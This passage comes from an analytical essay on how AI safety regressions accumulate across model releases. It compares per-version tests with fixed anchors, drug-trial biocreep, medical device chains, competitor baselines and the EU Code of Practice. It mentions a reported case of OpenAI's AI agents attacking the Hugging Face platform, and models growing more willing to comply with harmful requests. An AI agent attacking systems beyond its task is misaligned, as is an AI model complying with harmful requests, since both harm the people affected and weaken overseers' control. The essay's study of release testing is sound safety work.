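This is only weak evidence that such declines don't happen, because few people have been in a position to find one. The longest of these series covers four model generations, and outside researchers lose access to commercial models as providers retire them. Small changes are also hard to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier studies of drift, including one in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5 reversed within two months under an unchanged model name. None of those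 studies states the smallest change it could reliably detect. Most of these tests are too noisy to detect a loss of one point per version.

Still, developers try to make each model better, and the average score in *The Moving Target* went up, so a long decline across all behaviours seems unlikely. A decline seems much more plausible in one behaviour that the developer doesn't measure, or measures only against the last version.

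## Comparing with the last version: how small losses add up

A developer who tests each new version against the previous one usually accepts a small loss, because a small difference in scores may be noise. The *step tolerance* is the largest loss accepted from one version to the next. It limits the loss at each step, but on its own it sets no useful limit on the total loss over many versions.

Let $q_0$ be the quality of the first version and $q_k$ the quality after $k$ releases. If no release may lose more than $d$ against its predecessor, then

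$$q_0 - q_n = (q_0 - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2) + \dots + (q_{n-1} - q_n) \le nd,$$

because every intermediate version cancels out. With a step tolerance of 2 points, ten releases can lose 20 points and all of them pass. This is the worst case, and it happens only if every version uses its full allowance, but the rule guarantees nothing better.

How close a real series comes to the worst case depends on whether its changes point the same way. A steady loss of $m$ per release grows in proportion to the number of releases, to $nm$. If the changes are random instead, independent of each other and as often up as down, gains cancel many of the losses. The variances of the steps add up, so if each step has standard deviation $s$, the typical distance from the start is only $s\sqrt{n}$. For steps of half a point, this gives:

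| Releases | Steady loss | Typical distance if random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 25 | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 50 points | 5 points |

Real series probably mix steady loss with random change. If scores fall by an average of $m$ per release and the random changes have a typical size of $s$, the accumulated loss overtakes the accumulated random change after about $(s/m)^2$ releases. For an average loss of 0.1 points and random changes of 0.5 points, that takes 25 releases. In the audit of four model families in *The Moving Target*, scores fell in 19 of 40 steps, which looks much more like random change than steady loss.

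There are still reasons to expect a steady loss in some behaviours. A developer who makes each version less inclined to refuse harmless requests may also make it slightly more willing to answer harmful ones. Developers also accept some updates that only look like improvements. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) tested accepting every update that scored higher on validation data, using conventional classifiers rather than chatbots. Between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of the accepted updates were no better, or worse, on fresh data. Among updates with gains of half a point or less, the share was 38 to 64 per cent. This happens because the developer picks the best-scoring of many candidates, and the winner's score is partly luck.

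### Ten releases, all within the limit

Suppose a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and each new release raises that rate by 0.5 percentage points. The developer compares each release with its predecessor by sending 5,000 independent prompts to each version, and passes the release if its observed rate is at most 2 points higher. After ten releases, the true rate is 7 per cent.

The standard error of the difference between two observed rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

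$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{5000} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{5000}}.$$

For the first release, which moves from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the standard error is 0.30 points. The release fails only if the observed rise is more than 2 points. Since the true rise is 0.5, the observed rise would have to be too high by more than five standard errors. For the tenth release, the standard error is 0.50 points, and the chance of failing is still 0.14 per cent.

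| Release | True rate | SE against predecessor | Chance of failing against predecessor | True rise since first version | SE against first version | Chance of failing against first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.30 | under 0.001% | 0.5 | 0.30 | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.35 | 0.001% | 1.5 | 0.33 | 6% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.38 | 0.004% | 2.0 | 0.34 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 0.40 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 0.35 | 92% |
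| 6 | 5.0% | 0.43 | 0.02% | 3.0 | 0.37 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.50 | 0.14% | 5.0 | 0.41 | almost 100% |

The chance that any of the ten releases fails against its predecessor is about 0.4 per cent. If the developer keeps the same number of prompts and the same 2-point limit but measures the rise since the first version, release 5 has about a 92 per cent chance of failing.

Adding up the ten measured steps is a poor substitute for testing against the first version. Each step has its own sampling error, so the total would have a standard error of 1.3 points, about three times that of the direct comparison.

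The example assumes the prompts are independent. If the 5,000 prompts were 500 requests in ten wordings each, the standard errors could be up to three times as large.

### "No significant difference"

Many developers use a statistical test instead of a fixed limit and report "no significant difference" between a new version and the last. This can mean that the versions are alike, or that the test used too few prompts to tell them apart. A worse version is therefore more likely to pass when the developer uses fewer prompts. In the example, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would flag the first half-point rise about 52 per cent of the time with 5,000 prompts per version, but only 13 per cent of the time with 500.

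A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the new version. The tester first fixes a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The new version passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than that. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, write out the possible rules. Let $\hat D$ be the observed change in quality, $\sigma$ its standard error, $\varepsilon$ the margin and $z$ a constant (1.645 for 95 per cent confidence in one direction):

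- Observed score: release if $\hat D \ge -\varepsilon$.
- No detected harm: release if $\hat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$.
- Non-inferiority: release if $\hat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$.

The sign in front of $z\sigma$ determines whether uncertainty favours releasing the model or blocking it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that is truly 0.20 worse, with a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule releases it 56 per cent of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1 per cent. In a simulation with 32 categories of task, one of which had slipped 0.002 past its margin, the two rules released the model 99.7 and 2.6 per cent of the time respectively. Such a small slip beyond the margin would have done little extra damage, but the no-detected-harm rule offered almost no protection.

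OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report on a ChatGPT model, uses the weaker logic. It calls the model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. The table gives the percentage of answers without disallowed content for five of the eight categories.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Last change significant? |
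|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 | No |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 | Yes |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 | No |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 | Yes |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 | No |

The 7.7-point fall in the score for hate in the last step was not statistically significant, although a smaller fall of 5.1 points for sexual content was. So a score described as "comparable" can still have fallen by more than a few points. The score for sexual content involving minors fell three times in a row, by 11.4 points in total, and OpenAI did not flag the last fall when it compared the model with its predecessor. This is closer to the pattern in fisheries than the Gemma and GPT-4o cases are, although the middle fall, of 6.3 points, was not small.

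The scores overstate the danger in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and switched off the safeguards that surround the model. Outsiders can see the decline because OpenAI printed the scores for all four versions side by side. They could not have built the same series from separate reports, because the same model's score differed between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) lists GPT-5.1 Instant at 65.6 per cent on non-violent illicit behaviour, while the side-by-side comparison published two months later lists it at 90.7 per cent.

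The better test, for non-inferiority, needs more data. If a model and its successor both comply with 2 per cent of harmful requests, a developer needs about 1,100 prompts per version for the successor to pass 95 per cent of the time with a margin of 2 percentage points. A margin of 1 point requires about 4,200 prompts, and half a point about 17,000. Running both versions on the same prompts usually reduces these numbers, because the versions tend to fail on the same ones. With too little data, good versions fail the test too. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits and had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Their gate rejected every proposed update, including some that were more accurate on average.

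Even a good non-inferiority test does not prevent small losses from adding up, because it checks only whether the loss in a single step exceeds the margin. In the ten-release example, all ten versions would pass a test with a 2-point margin about 70 per cent of the time.

### A step tolerance and a total tolerance

The remedy is to add a *total tolerance*, the largest loss accepted since the fixed anchor. If $r_k$ is the rate of harmful compliance after release $k$, the double rule is

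$$r_k - r_{k-1} \le d \quad \text{and} \quad r_k - r_0 \le D.$$

The total tolerance $D$ stops the slow rise. The step tolerance $d$ is still useful because without it a single release could use up all of $D$. When a step fails, the developer also knows where to look, because only one version's changes can have caused the failure.

Comparing a model with the last version can give a different result from comparing it with a fixed reference point. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental-health conversations than the October version of its predecessor, but better than the August version. If the August version is the reference point, performance improved overall despite the slight decline since October.

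It makes sense to choose $D$ first, based on harm. If people send a model a million harmful requests a month, each extra percentage point means 10,000 more harmful answers. A developer who starts at 2 per cent and would accept at most 4 per cent has a total tolerance of 2 points.

Dividing $D$ by the planned number of releases rarely gives a workable $d$. Ten releases would get 0.2 points each, but the standard error is already 0.28 points when both rates are 2 per cent. An unchanged model would then fail about a quarter of the time, and at least one false alarm in ten releases would be almost certain. It is better to set $d$ well above the noise, at a jump large enough to deserve an investigation. Here, one point, or about 3.5 standard errors, would do. The step tolerance doesn't have to stop small losses from adding up, because the total tolerance does that.

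The developer must also decide how to treat uncertainty about the total. It could block a release if the observed rise since the anchor exceeds 2 points. A stricter rule would block the release unless the data rule out a rise of more than 2 points, as in a non-inferiority test. The table gives the chance of blocking with 5,000 prompts per version.

| True rise since the anchor | Observed rise must be at most 2 | Data must rule out more than 2 |
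|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 95% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 99.9% |

The stricter rule catches nearly every version that is half a point over the limit, but it also blocks more than half of those that are half a point under it. Blocking a release leads to retraining and delay, and users keep the old version with whatever faults the new one would have fixed. Suppose versions at 1.5 and at 2.5 points are equally common. For every hundred of each, the stricter rule blocks about 48 more acceptable releases and 8 more unacceptable ones, so it is worth using only if releasing a bad version is at least six times as bad as blocking a good one. That may well be true for serious harms. Otherwise, the developer can get more certainty from a larger test. With 20,000 prompts per version, the stricter rule blocks only 8 per cent of the versions at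 1.5 points.

Testing more behaviours also makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer checks 20 independent behaviours, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model will set off at least one about 64 per cent of the time. Retesting on fresh prompts rules out many of these. But a developer can defeat the rule by submitting new candidates until one passes. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a developer who submitted 100 unacceptable candidates to a test with a 5 per cent error rate got at least one accepted 97.5 per cent of the time. Tightening the test to allow for the number of candidates reduced this to 3 per cent.

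An error in the anchor's own score lasts longer, because it affects every later comparison. If chance puts the anchor's measured rate at 2.4 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, every later version is allowed an extra 0.4 percentage points. The anchor should therefore have a larger test than an ordinary release.

The score the developer counts from also matters. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model that generates its own training tasks, with a gate of this general kind. A new version may lose at most 5 points on the test set of any earlier release and at most 2 points on a frozen set of general tasks. The frozen set limits the total loss only if the developer measures the 2 points from a fixed score. If the developer measures them from the current release's score, ten releases could lose a total of 20 points on the same test.

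### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for longer. When an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers try to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a slightly weaker drug if it has fewer side effects. But the new drug can then become the standard for the next trial, and after several rounds a useless drug could pass, a problem statisticians call *biocreep*.

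In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated how often this would happen. Each run began with a placebo trial of an effective drug, in which the rate of events, such as deaths, was 1.5 times as high in untreated patients as in treated ones. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each comparing a new drug with an approved one. To be approved, the new drug had to retain at least half of the comparator's effect. In most of the simulations, the approved drug with the highest estimated effect became the next comparator. They counted a drug as ineffective if the true ratio of the untreated event rate to the treated rate was 1.10 or less, and as harmful if it was below 1. They ran each setting 1,000 times. The ranges below cover different assumptions about the quality of new drugs, in the smallest trials, which stopped after 100 events.

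| Conditions | Runs that approved an ineffective drug | Runs that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 0–6.0% | 0–1.0% |
| Effects vary at random from trial to trial | 0–13.3% | 0–3.1% |
| Effects weaken steadily from trial to trial | 0–16.3% | 0–4.9% |
| Effects weaken, and new drugs are on average slightly worse than the current standard | 3.1–23.3% | 2.0–12.7% |
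| The same, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the comparator | 8.5–44.0% | 5.4–28.2% |

Creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant and the analysis allowed for uncertainty about the comparator. The highest rate of creep, 6 per cent, came from a setting in which most new drugs were weak to begin with, and larger trials cut it to 1 per cent. When effects weakened over time, larger trials helped much less, and the highest rate was still 10.2 per cent with 500 events per trial.

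The results depended heavily on how effective new drugs were on average. In one setting, new drugs varied little in effectiveness and were on average slightly weaker than the first drug. When that average stayed fixed, no runs led to the approval of an ineffective drug. When it fell along with the current standard, 23.3 per cent of runs did. If new drugs were on average as good as the current standard, the figure was 0.2 per cent. This fits the derivation above, in which a long chain does much more harm when its steps tend downwards than when they go both ways.

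Everson-Stewart and Emerson also found that, in the runs that went wrong, the first trial had overestimated its drug's effect by more than usual, and this error carried over into every later comparison.

These are simulations, and evidence from actual trials is harder to interpret. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, reports in its title that the margins researchers chose gave no protection on average. It mentions that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the cost of very large trials. Poorly run trials add to the risk, since anything that blurs the difference between two treatments makes them look equivalent. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 per cent of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from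 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. An unreliable judge has a similar effect on AI tests. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, a true rise of 2.5 points in the rate of harmful answers will appear as a rise of 2.

### The same chain in medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the idea to diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill people that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people that it clears). They counted an update as acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and gained on at least one.

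In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, models first improved, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved model over 50 repetitions.

| Each update must be acceptable against | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
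|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In the simulation of gradual decline, comparing with the last version allowed about nine updates and lost about 7 points. Comparing with the first version prevented this but did badly in the other simulation, because once the models had improved by several points, later ones could lose much of the gain and still seem acceptable compared with the original. A total tolerance measured only from the first version has the same weakness, which the developer can correct by also comparing each release with the best earlier version. This comparison needs to allow for chance, which probably contributed to the best version's score.

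Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations, but it slowed down good updates. When the manufacturer proposed a large improvement every time, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3 per cent under this policy, 77.1 when updates were compared with the last version, and 79.0 when every update went through. Feng and colleagues also warn that their stricter policies cannot control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices, and suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years.

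### Which conditions hold for AI releases

Keeping effects constant is easier for AI than for drugs, because a stored model's true rate on the same prompts doesn't change. The test can still lose relevance as users find new ways to make harmful requests, much as the simulated drugs lost their effect when the patients changed.

Release decisions can allow for uncertainty in test scores, but many do not. If a developer releases a version because no significant loss appeared, uncertainty counts in the version's favour. Small tests also make simple rules unreliable. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a gate that goes by observed scores, using tests of 20 to 200 questions. The gate let through 29 to 42 per cent of candidates that were truly 5 points worse.

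In the drug simulations, every comparison was also tied to the placebo trial, because a new drug had to retain half of an effect measured against placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins on the original placebo data for this reason. When each AI model is compared only with its predecessor, there is no such fixed reference unless the developer adds one by testing against the first version or setting an absolute limit.

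A fixed pool of new candidates is the condition least likely to hold. Developers often build a new version by training the current one further, so a loss in one version can carry over to the next. This resembles the simulations in which the average new drug moved with the standard. If pursuing other goals makes a behaviour worse in each version, the conditions are close to those that produced the 23 per cent.

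## Choosing the reference in release rules

A total tolerance must be measured from some reference, and the developer's own first version is only one option. For dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, developers more often look at *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds compared with a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) generally approve of this measure in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so a model's *absolute risk*, the total, is hard to quantify.

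The result depends heavily on the baseline, and some baselines move much more than others.

| Reference | What it measures well | How it can move |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | The effect of the latest changes | With every release |
| A competitor's model | Whether people could get the same help elsewhere | Whenever a competitor releases a model or changes its safeguards |
| The world at a fixed date, such as 2023 | The total change since then | Not in principle, but it gets harder to reconstruct |
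| The world without AI | Everything that AI has added | As other tools improve |
| Human performance | Whether a model can replace scarce expertise | With the choice of people and the tools they use |
| A written absolute limit | Whether the risk is acceptable at all | Only when someone rewrites it |

Even references that look fixed can shift. Suppose testers measure how much a model helps novices with a laboratory task by comparing novices who use the model with a control group who have only a search engine. In 2023, the control group would have had almost no AI help. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so testers who repeat the study with the same instructions will give the control group some AI help. The measured benefit of the model may then shrink even though the model has become more capable. A human baseline can shift in the same way if the humans have started to work with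 AI.

### Before AI or after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reduces the choice of baseline to two main types. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

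In an invented example, 5 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and each new model from any developer raises that share by three percentage points.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Rise over the best existing model | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
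| 5 | 20% | 3 points | 15 points |

If developers accept a rise of up to 4 points over the post-AI baseline, all five models pass. If they accept up to 10 points over the pre-AI baseline, model 4 fails. Small increases add up here as they do across one company's versions, but these models may come from five different companies, none of which has tested the whole series. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

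The post-AI figure is still a correct measure of the risk a single release adds. If model 4 is available and will stay available, blocking model 5 prevents a rise from 17 to 20 per cent, not from 5 to 20, and a company deciding on that release needs to know this. But the figure doesn't help anyone decide whether 20 per cent is tolerable, and a company that looks only at marginal risk never has to make that decision.

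The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this gradual escalation "risk creep" in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The report adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. It also gives arguments against static historical standards. A developer that keeps to the 2023 standard may fall behind less careful rivals, and probably can't keep to it for long unless the whole industry does. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

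The last of these objections is a good one, but it applies more to judging whether a capability is acceptable than to measuring it. If hospitals or software companies improve their defences, a capability that was dangerous in 2023 may do less harm later. A developer can still measure the rise since 2023 and then argue separately that society can now cope with more of it. Readers can then see both the total change and the reason for accepting it.

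A developer can also use both kinds of baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy in mid-2025 used a fixed 2023 baseline when first assessing a model, before safeguards. The company considered its competitors only when deciding whether it could relax the safeguards it normally required.

### Competitors as the baseline

Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

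| Company | Policy as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
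| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered the uplift over currently available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Considered the uplift over public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons in any detail. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already created a serious risk, Anthropic would add only a little to it. OpenAI argued that such a release by another developer would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce the risk. Google made the related point that some measures lose much of their value to society unless the whole field adopts them.

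These are reasonable arguments. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a company that refuses the same requests will frustrate legitimate researchers and stop few attackers. Safeguards also take time and money, and a careful developer that loses its customers to a careless one hasn't made them safer. Williams and colleagues point out that the companies do not mention competition as a motive, and that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff.

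Both companies attached conditions. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI said it would first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Under these conditions, OpenAI's safeguards could still fall to just above its competitor's level.

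### Would the total risk stay the same?

To justify lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish three things, according to Williams and colleagues:

- *The other model has passed the capability threshold.* Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.
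- *The other model's safeguards are weaker.* Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't see all of them by observing the model's behaviour.
- *Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.* The company has to decide what counts as meaningful and which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much.

A company under commercial pressure to relax its safeguards has an incentive to overestimate a competitor's model and underestimate the protections around it, because both errors favor relaxing the safeguards.

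Whether the total risk stays the same depends on what happens to the people a safeguard would have stopped. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to misuse company A's model. A share $p$ get past its safeguards, and a share $s$ of those it blocks succeed with a competitor's model instead. The number who succeed is

$$N = 1000\,[\,p + (1-p)s\,].$$

If company B's safeguards let through 10 per cent, company A could relax its own from 1 per cent to 9 per cent and still be more protective than B. The number of people who succeed each month would then rise by $80(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of those blocked by A who succeed elsewhere. The total doesn't change if all of them succeed elsewhere, but it rises by 40 if half do and by 72 if only a tenth do.

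Williams and colleagues list conditions under which the total risk of misuse would stay constant. Bad actors would have to know about the riskier model and be able to switch to it easily. Both conditions affect $s$, and Williams and colleagues call both questionable. A well-known model may attract people who have never heard of the riskier one, and running a downloaded model takes more skill than using a website. Bad actors must also gain nothing from using the two models together, and the brief describes this as unlikely because models have different strengths. If bad actors do gain something, the total can rise even when $s$ is 1.

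The argument for relative assessment is weaker still for accidents. People who receive harmful health advice were not looking for it, so those whom A's safeguards protect won't usually seek the same harm elsewhere. This means $s$ in the formula is close to zero, and almost every additional failure adds to the total. For loss of control, two models that each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster have a combined chance of nearly 2 per cent. Two dangerous models might also interact in ways nobody has predicted.

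So the companies' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, and even then it holds only when an equally capable and poorly protected model is well known and easy to use. It's a weak reason to relax protections for ordinary users.

Meta's wording causes a separate problem when two models could each enable the same attack. Neither model is necessary for the attack, so on a literal reading neither is critical. It is unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice. Williams and colleagues give a legal analogy in which a worker worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

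### Policies that move

A written limit stays fixed only until its author revises it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

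OpenAI's 2023 framework had no provision about competitors, but the company added one in April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Policies can also become stricter. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept some narrower provisions.

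Developers wrote their first policies before they had much experience with the risks, so they have good reasons to revise them. But a reader who compares each version only with the last can miss how far a policy has moved since 2023. The first version of a policy needs to stay available for comparison, as does the first version of a model.

### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has set out in more detail when a developer may rely on an earlier model. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

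The main rule in that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires an absolute judgment of risk. A developer may release a model only if it finds the serious risks acceptable, with a safety margin. To decide this, the developer normally defines measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one higher than any the model has reached. The developer sets these tiers itself, so they can move too, but it must justify them and log and explain every change to its framework.

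Comparing a new model with an earlier one lets a developer skip some of the work. If the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to get independent outsiders to evaluate it for that risk before release, or give them free access afterwards. The developer may also avoid publishing a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models.

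To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

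The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must have received the report. The developer also needs enough information about the reference model and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. However, a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had this assessment, as long as it meets the other requirements.

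A developer might fully assess model A, release model B as similarly safe to A, and then want to release model C as similarly safe to B. The chapter does not address such chains of comparisons directly, but B probably can't serve as the reference, because a reference from after July 2025 must have completed the full process and B skipped parts of it. If A loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or complete the skipped parts, which also suggests that B's assessment was not complete.

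A developer might reply that B did complete the process, in the reduced form that the Code allows. The AI Office would have to decide whether that counts. The answer matters because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability. Those increases can't add up far if every model is compared with A, but they could if B became the reference for C, and C for D. Such a chain does much less harm when every model has gone through the full assessment, because each has then been judged in absolute terms.

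The Code makes it hard to use a competitor's model as the reference for safety, because the developer needs to know about that model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders rarely know enough about a commercial model. For security against theft, however, the Code uses a moving reference. A developer doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This reference rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model, and it can hardly come down again, because nobody can recall the copies. A moving reference makes sense here, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is weaker than a free one.

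The AI Act also contains a moving baseline. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and its rules on systemic risk cover only risks specific to such capabilities. A model could therefore drop out of the category without changing, because better models have appeared. The Act also has a fixed threshold. It presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say that this threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and want the Commission to update the threshold.

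Their proposal would focus a small regulator on the newest risks. But a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2028, even if ten others can do it better. There is little practical experience with any of this, because the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start only in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

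### Medical devices: a long chain of predecessors

The United States has used chains of comparison for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold legally, called the *predicate*. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way. Some chains end in products that were already on sale in 1976 and had never had to pass a review of their safety and effectiveness, much like the older AI models that the EU Code accepts as references.

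Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. The implant was DePuy's ASR XL, which the company recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The regulator had cleared it without requiring a clinical trial, and its predicates went back to hip implants from before 1976. At each step, the manufacturer had to show equivalence to earlier products, but nobody had to provide clinical evidence that the resulting combination of parts worked safely in patients.

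The procedure is defensible because most new devices differ only slightly from older ones, and a full trial for each small change would delay improvements and make them more expensive. The regulator can also ask for more data, including clinical data, when a difference raises new questions. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing the procedure but stressed that it was not claiming that devices already cleared this way were unsafe. A single recalled implant, chosen because it failed, can't show how often chains lead to harm.

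The case does show that a long series of comparisons can't replace evidence about the device itself. The EU Code is stricter than 510(k) about when a reference stops being valid. Under 510(k), a device can remain a valid predicate after its manufacturer has withdrawn it, unless the authorities forced it off the market. Under the Code, an AI model can't remain a reference once there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the developer must then reconsider the models that relied on it.

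### Choosing more than one reference

Relative rules can raise standards as well as lower them. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If operators keep making their systems safer, that reference becomes stricter over time. The provisions about AI competitors work the other way, because the developer with the weakest safeguards gives others a reason to relax theirs.

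A developer can use several references as long as each has a clear purpose. It should use the written absolute limit to decide whether a release is acceptable. A comparison with a fixed date or an early model shows how much of the allowance the developer has already used, and a comparison with the previous version helps to find the cause of a change. A comparison with a competitor's model can show how much good a safeguard still does. If a developer relaxes a safeguard because it does little good given what a competitor has released, it should publish the total rise in risk since the fixed date along with the marginal rise, so that the next company to make the same argument has to start from the total.

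## Building and preserving fixed anchors

A developer can compare a new model with an early version only if someone has kept enough of that version, and with hosted models there may be little time to do so. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in medical research papers. In 42 per cent of them, the model was already retired by the publication date or was due to be retired within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. A record meant to last several years therefore has to stay useful after the old model is retired.

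### What to freeze

Suppose a small team wants to track how often successive models comply with harmful requests and still be able to use the record in five years. The team should store the following before the first test.

| What to keep | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|
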